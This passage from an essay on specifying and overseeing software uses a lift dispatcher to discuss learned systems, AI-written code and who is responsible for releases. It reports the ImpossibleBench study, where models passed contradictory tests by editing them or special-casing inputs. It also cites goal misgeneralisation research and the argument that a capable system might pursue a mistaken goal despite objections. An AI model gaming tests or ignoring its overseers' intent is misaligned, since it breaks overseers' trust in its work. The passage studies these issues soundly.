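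The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a safety case can be worse than nothing if it makes people stop looking for hazards. But without a safety case, the team would still have made the same assumptions, and nobody outside it could have examined them. An organisation can reduce the danger by paying someone independent to try to refute the argument. It can also check whether the analysis ever changed the design, as the hazard table did when it led to a cable between the fire alarm and the dispatcher. If nothing changed, the analysis may only have recorded what the team already believed.

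### Systems that nobody should build

All of these practices assume that the system should exist. Grodzinsky and colleagues cite Joseph Weizenbaum and Bill Joy, who argued that developers can choose what to work on and should be careful about whether to explore some areas at all. They also quote a precautionary principle from John Weckert and James Moor, under which people should either avoid an action that might cause harm or take measures to minimise or eliminate the harm.

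Almost anything might cause harm, even a staircase, so the effect of this principle depends mostly on which measures it requires. Refusing to build something can also lead to deaths. Borenstein and colleagues note that nearly 1.3 million people die on the roads each year, and they quote the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's estimate that automated driving could save about a million lives a year. They propose requiring companies to show in monitored test-track trials that their cars do not make roads less safe, and they compare this to the trials that drug companies must run. Under such a rule, a system would stay off the market if its mistakes were severe and irreversible and its designers could offer neither a safe fallback nor a way to notice the mistakes in time.

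Some systems should not be built even if their specifications have no gaps. Volkswagen's software helped cars evade emissions inspections, as its designers intended, and one estimate attributes 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra pollution. A proof of correctness or a better fallback would only have made the evasion more reliable. The designers could not have justified this objective to the people breathing the exhaust, so they should not have written the software.

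## Does the view still hold when parts are learned or the code is written by AI?

The view that a narrow system is a human skill turned into code assumes that people wrote the code. With Volkswagen's software, anyone with access could find the lines that recognised an inspection and ask who had put them there. A trained network has no such lines, and a program produced by an AI system does, but possibly no person wrote them. The view therefore needs to be re-examined in both cases.

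### From written rules to written instructions

Engineers can move the lift dispatcher away from hand-written code one step at a time.

| How the dispatcher chooses a car | What people write | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Every rule, and the claims about how lifts move | Every line |
| Search with a written objective | The score, the simulated building and the possible actions | The score, and the resulting policy if it is short enough to read |
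| Written formula with learned traffic prediction | The formula, and what to predict from which records | The formula, and how the predictions compare with actual arrivals |
| Learned policy | The reward, the simulation and the training procedure | What the policy does in tests |
| General AI model with written instructions | The instructions, plus the developer's own guidelines and training procedure | The instructions, the model's answers and any reasoning it writes out |

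Search leaves the written objective in place, and so does learned traffic prediction, which changes the world model instead. Suppose the engineers add a term to the cost formula for people who have not called yet:

cost = wait + delay + 12*p*

Here *p* is the number of people that a learned component predicts will be in the lobby during the next minute, and each of them would wait 12 seconds longer if this car left. The 12*p* term applies only to a car standing in the lobby. Suppose someone on floor 4 presses a button while car 1 is idle in the lobby and car 2 is idle on floor 8. Car 1 could reach her in 6 seconds and car 2 in 8, so car 1's cost is 6 + 12*p* and car 2's is 8. The dispatcher sends car 2 whenever *p* is greater than 1/6.

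The engineers can read the formula and check the predictions against the number of people who turn up. But the records may understate demand. If a wheelchair user on floor 6 keeps finding the cars full and stops calling, the records will show less demand there. If the engineers also use the predictions to position idle cars, fewer cars will wait near that floor, even though nobody wrote a rule to keep them away. More people will then give up, and the next year's records will show even less demand.

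If the engineers replace the formula with a learned policy, like the Amsterdam network, they can still constrain its output with written rules. For instance, a short program could reject any assignment from the network that sends a car to a floor on fire.

The last step is to connect the lifts to a general model and tell it, "Keep waits short, don't leave anyone waiting too long, and give priority to people who need it." The owner could have said the same to a human attendant. An engineer could deduce from the original eight lines that everyone would get a lift within 106 seconds. No one could deduce that from this instruction, so the owner loses the guarantee. In return, she may get better behaviour in cases she forgot. The model has learned from human writing what wheelchairs and fires are, so with a camera it might respond sensibly to both, even if nobody had mentioned them.

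### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of general models have to write instructions for nearly every situation at once. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, but it relies mostly on what lawyers call standards, explaining what the company values and why, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

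Both documents work more like the requirement *R*. Neither is a specification in Jackson's sense, because no computer executes it. Developers use the text in training, for example by having a model compare possible answers with it, and the trained parameters then determine what the model does. Nobody has a readable *S* from which to deduce *R*, so developers have to test how closely the model follows the text.

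Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did. A system would do badly if it responded to a request for coffee by providing a coffee plantation instead of a cup. The measure would be useful, but someone would first have to decide what each user meant, which is easy for coffee and much harder for "give priority to people who need it".

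In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how well written specifications settle conflicts between values. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and used language models to write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values. One request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, which can be good for business but unfair to some customers. The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, or roughly a quarter.

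The companies may want their models to behave differently, so not all of this divergence points to a fault in their documents. But five of the models came from OpenAI, so the same Model Spec applied to all of them. On requests where these five disagreed strongly, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all of them to break the Model Spec. The language models that judged compliance disagreed about what the text required. The researchers also found contradictions in it, such as between assuming that users mean well and withholding information that some users might misuse. They presented these mainly as examples, so the study does not show what share of the text is contradictory.

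The requests were designed to force conflicts, so ordinary users will run into conflicts less often than these figures suggest. Both companies have also revised their documents since. Still, reasonable readers of the same text can disagree about what it requires, as with the 52 programs for the same speed limits, and a longer text leaves more to disagree about.

Models can also ignore clear instructions. In *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written description. A model could pass only by ignoring the description, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs. On one set of tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On a set of simpler problems, its pass rate fell from over 90% to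 about 1% when the researchers told it to stop and report any contradiction.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so these rates don't describe current models. The experiment differs from the case of the sorting program that returned an empty list, where the mistake was in the score. In *ImpossibleBench*, the model had a correct description of the task but tried to pass the tests instead.

### Programs that nobody wrote

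Models like these now write much of the software that people used to write by hand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May. Both companies were reporting on themselves, both sell AI tools for programmers, and they may have measured the share of code differently. We can infer little from these figures about who made the decisions, because an engineer may have described the design in ten pages or in one sentence.

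Suppose the building's owner asks an AI model for a lift dispatcher and gets the same eight lines of code. The program is as explicit and narrow as before, and no closer to being a moral agent. It sends the same cars to the same callers, and the proof that no car leaves floors 1 to 8 is still valid.

People may know less about code that a model writes. The programmer who wrote line 8 knew that idle cars would go to the lobby, even if she had not thought about fires. If a model wrote line 8 and nobody read it, no person chose that rule. Engineers who use machine search to find a formula still write the score that selects it. But the owner of an AI-written dispatcher may have written only "make me a lift dispatcher", in which case the objective, mean waiting time, also came from the model.

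People can have the same control over AI-written code that Matthias attributed to the traditional coder, since they can inspect and change any line of it. But they no longer come to understand the program by writing it, so someone has to set aside time to read it.

### Writing, reviewing or releasing

In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a language model that accidentally puts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. The developer skims the change and approves it. The program later fails, and a student cannot enrol. According to Camargo, the model produced the faulty expression, and reviewing it did not make the developer its author. But this doesn't settle who should have caught the fault, who could have stopped the release, or who must now get the student enrolled, and each question may have a different answer.

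People seem to make a similar distinction. Camargo cites a 2026 study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. The more the AI contributed, the less participants felt the code was theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for it stayed comparatively stable. They expressed these attitudes when nothing had gone wrong, and people may feel differently after a failure.

If one party can write code and another be responsible for it in this way, the view has put too much weight on who wrote the code. Writing a line was a good reason to hold someone responsible mainly because the writer usually knew what the line did and could have written something else. When a model writes the code, reviewers are the obvious people to take over that knowledge and control.

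Software companies' terms of service already put the responsibility on the user. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared such terms with the official documentation of four AI coding tools. Two tools require a person to act before the agent's code is merged into the main codebase, and a third only advises it. The fourth's documentation describes an agent that can approve changes itself if their risk is below a threshold the customer sets. The terms for Cursor, one of the four, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates them itself and records the evaluation as an approval.

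Farrag and Saber found no documented way to record whether a user had done the checking that the terms require. They studied what companies publish, not what developers do, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Other readers refuted five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documents, so its remaining claims of this kind warrant some caution.

A code reviewer's approval was weak evidence of careful checking even before AI tools existed. In a study that Farrag and Saber cite, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% were about defects, while about twice as many suggested improvements to the code. AI tools make the problem worse if they produce code faster than people can read it. A reviewer who approves 30 changes of 200 lines in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, or less than 5 seconds per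 line. If she misses a fault, the manager who set the pace is a better candidate for blame, and blaming her would make her the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish described.

So the people who decide to release the program are the ones most clearly responsible for it. Even if they wrote none of the code, they can ask for tests, require a fallback, reduce the number of changes or refuse to release it. They can also know how little anyone has checked. If a company lets an agent approve changes below a risk threshold, the people who chose the threshold have decided in advance to release whatever falls below it.

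Camargo argues for judging the service and the process that produces it, not just the code. For example, when an enrolment system repeats a failed request, the student must end up with a valid place and must not pay twice. It isn't enough for the code that repeats the request to run. People can write such criteria without knowing how the program works. They can also have the same model produce the program several times and see how often the results are acceptable. They learn more about the next version this way than by inspecting one result.

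Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that people should also be held responsible because no machine begins to act until someone starts it. He imagines an automated car factory where a part is missing one day. The robots make a substitute out of other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. In his view, the robots didn't decide anything, because their program already allowed for such adaptation. But he admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible.

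Pressing a button is a poor basis for responsibility, since nobody would blame a lift passenger for where the lift goes next. The example is a more convincing argument about the responsibility of whoever installed robots that improvise. That person knew the factory might build something outside the design, even if she could not have known what.

Another approach is that the machine itself could sometimes be held responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign where useful. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owners are out of reach, even though the ship isn't conscious. The paper suggests similar treatment for an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

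This could be a sensible way to compensate people when a machine has money but no owner. It does not help with the lift dispatcher, which has no money. If a court held only the dispatcher responsible, the injured passenger would get nothing, and the owner and manufacturer would have less reason to make the lifts safer.

### Is narrow software evidence about general systems?

Most narrow software does roughly what people want, and some people infer from this that general AI systems will too. According to one version of the argument, faulty software usually crashes, freezes or halts, which harms its own functioning. Warnings about general AI describe a much stranger fault, in which the system does everything brilliantly except pursue the right goal. To build such a system, engineers would have to give it thousands of intended abilities, including detecting and preventing errors better than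 people can. It would be odd if engineers that good at avoiding mistakes made a disastrous one about the goal.

A related argument is that a system seems too stupid to be a threat if it badly misunderstands what people want. For example, someone might tell a general system to make people happy, and it might decide to put everyone on a drip of a pleasure-inducing drug, unable to see that they meant something else even though they all object.

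The usual reply is that the system might see the mistake and not care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes this position to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. On his account, the system would understand that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because they had not programmed it to want what they wanted. The programmers also could not leave the problem to the finished system, however clever it was, because they would have to give it some goal before it could help them.

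The accidents with narrow systems count against the first argument, because in many of them the software kept working. MCAS and Robodebt ran as designed. Ariane 5 was an exception, since its guidance units shut down and this destroyed the rocket. Narrow software quite often works well while serving a bad objective or relying on a false assumption. People usually recover because the software controls only a few things and someone can switch it off or correct it. Neither would necessarily be true of a very capable general system.

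But the reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that programmers write the goal by hand and that the system then maximises exactly that goal. Today's general models learn their behaviour from human writing and from training on instructions in ordinary language, and they usually do what their users mean. This is some evidence, though far from conclusive, that developers can train a system to act on people's intentions as well as understand them. *ImpossibleBench* found that GPT-5 could usually avoid exploiting the tests when asked to report contradictions, so it probably hadn't exploited them earlier because it misunderstood the task. Good behaviour on tasks that people can check is also weaker evidence about tasks they can't.

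Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get most of the benefits of general AI from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single general agent. Some of these services would develop new ones. His example of a bounded task is translation, which ends when the system outputs the translated text. A translation system might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but it would not need plans about the future of the world. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its effort on translating.

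Drexler also wants to separate development from use. A translation system does not need the ability to redesign itself, because a separate process can develop the next version. Engineers can then test a stable product extensively before they release it.

Bounded tasks are also easier to describe. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that telling a system how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects would be difficult, but perhaps simpler than describing everything that people value. The task must also have an end, so that the system gains nothing from further effort. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* includes the story of a sorcerer's apprentice who floods the house because he enchants a broom to fetch water without telling it when to stop. One assumption behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems is that more of what the objective mentions always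 raises the score, which is not true of a goal with an end.

Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help bad actors and make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. Companies already sell such systems, including the coding agents that Farrag and Saber studied. Each piece of work these systems do can still be a bounded task, but a bounded task can be badly specified. Calculating someone's benefits is a tightly bounded task, and Robodebt did it wrongly hundreds of thousands of times. Drexler's proposal limits the harm a gap in the specification can do and gives people a better chance of finding the gap, but they still have to look for it.

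The lift owner could apply his separation of development from use straight away. A general model could write the dispatcher's code. Engineers could read and test the code and prove what they can about it, and the building could then run those eight lines instead of the model.

### A difference of kind or of degree

One argument that hand-written and learned systems differ only in degree is that the categories overlap. MYCIN and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation both contained numbers that people had chosen by testing. A learned component can also be very simple. If the lift's traffic predictor has three fitted numbers, an engineer can understand it in a minute, while few people could have kept XCON's 6,200 rules in mind. Engineers have even proved properties of some trained networks, as Guy Katz and colleagues did in 2017 for 300-node networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance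 system. On this view, the important things are a system's size and how much of it people have checked, and whether a person wrote it is only a rough guide to both.

This is persuasive about how well people can predict a system's behaviour, but hand-written and trained systems also differ in where the objective is. When a search program minimises the quantity defined in line 5, an engineer can read that line to find out what the objective is. Training uses the reward to adjust a network's parameters, and the finished network need not contain anything that corresponds to the reward.

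In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned a different behavior that also earned the reward during training, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the definition of the reward.

Similarly, a lift-dispatching network trained only on mornings when everyone arrived through the lobby might learn to keep cars near the lobby rather than to reduce waiting. It would then keep sending cars there when the lobby was closed. Line 8 of the hand-written dispatcher has the same fault, but an engineer can find and delete it. The network may have no single part to delete, and retraining it could change what it does on other days.

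That is a good reason to say that a learned policy differs in kind from a hand-written program, but it does not apply to every system with a learned component. The dispatcher that predicts traffic still has a written objective, so people can read what it is designed to minimise even when they cannot explain a particular prediction. The reason doesn't apply to AI-written code either, because line 5 is just as readable if a model wrote it. However, the owner who asked for "a lift dispatcher" won't learn that it ignores people who have not yet pressed a button unless she, or someone she trusts, reads the code.
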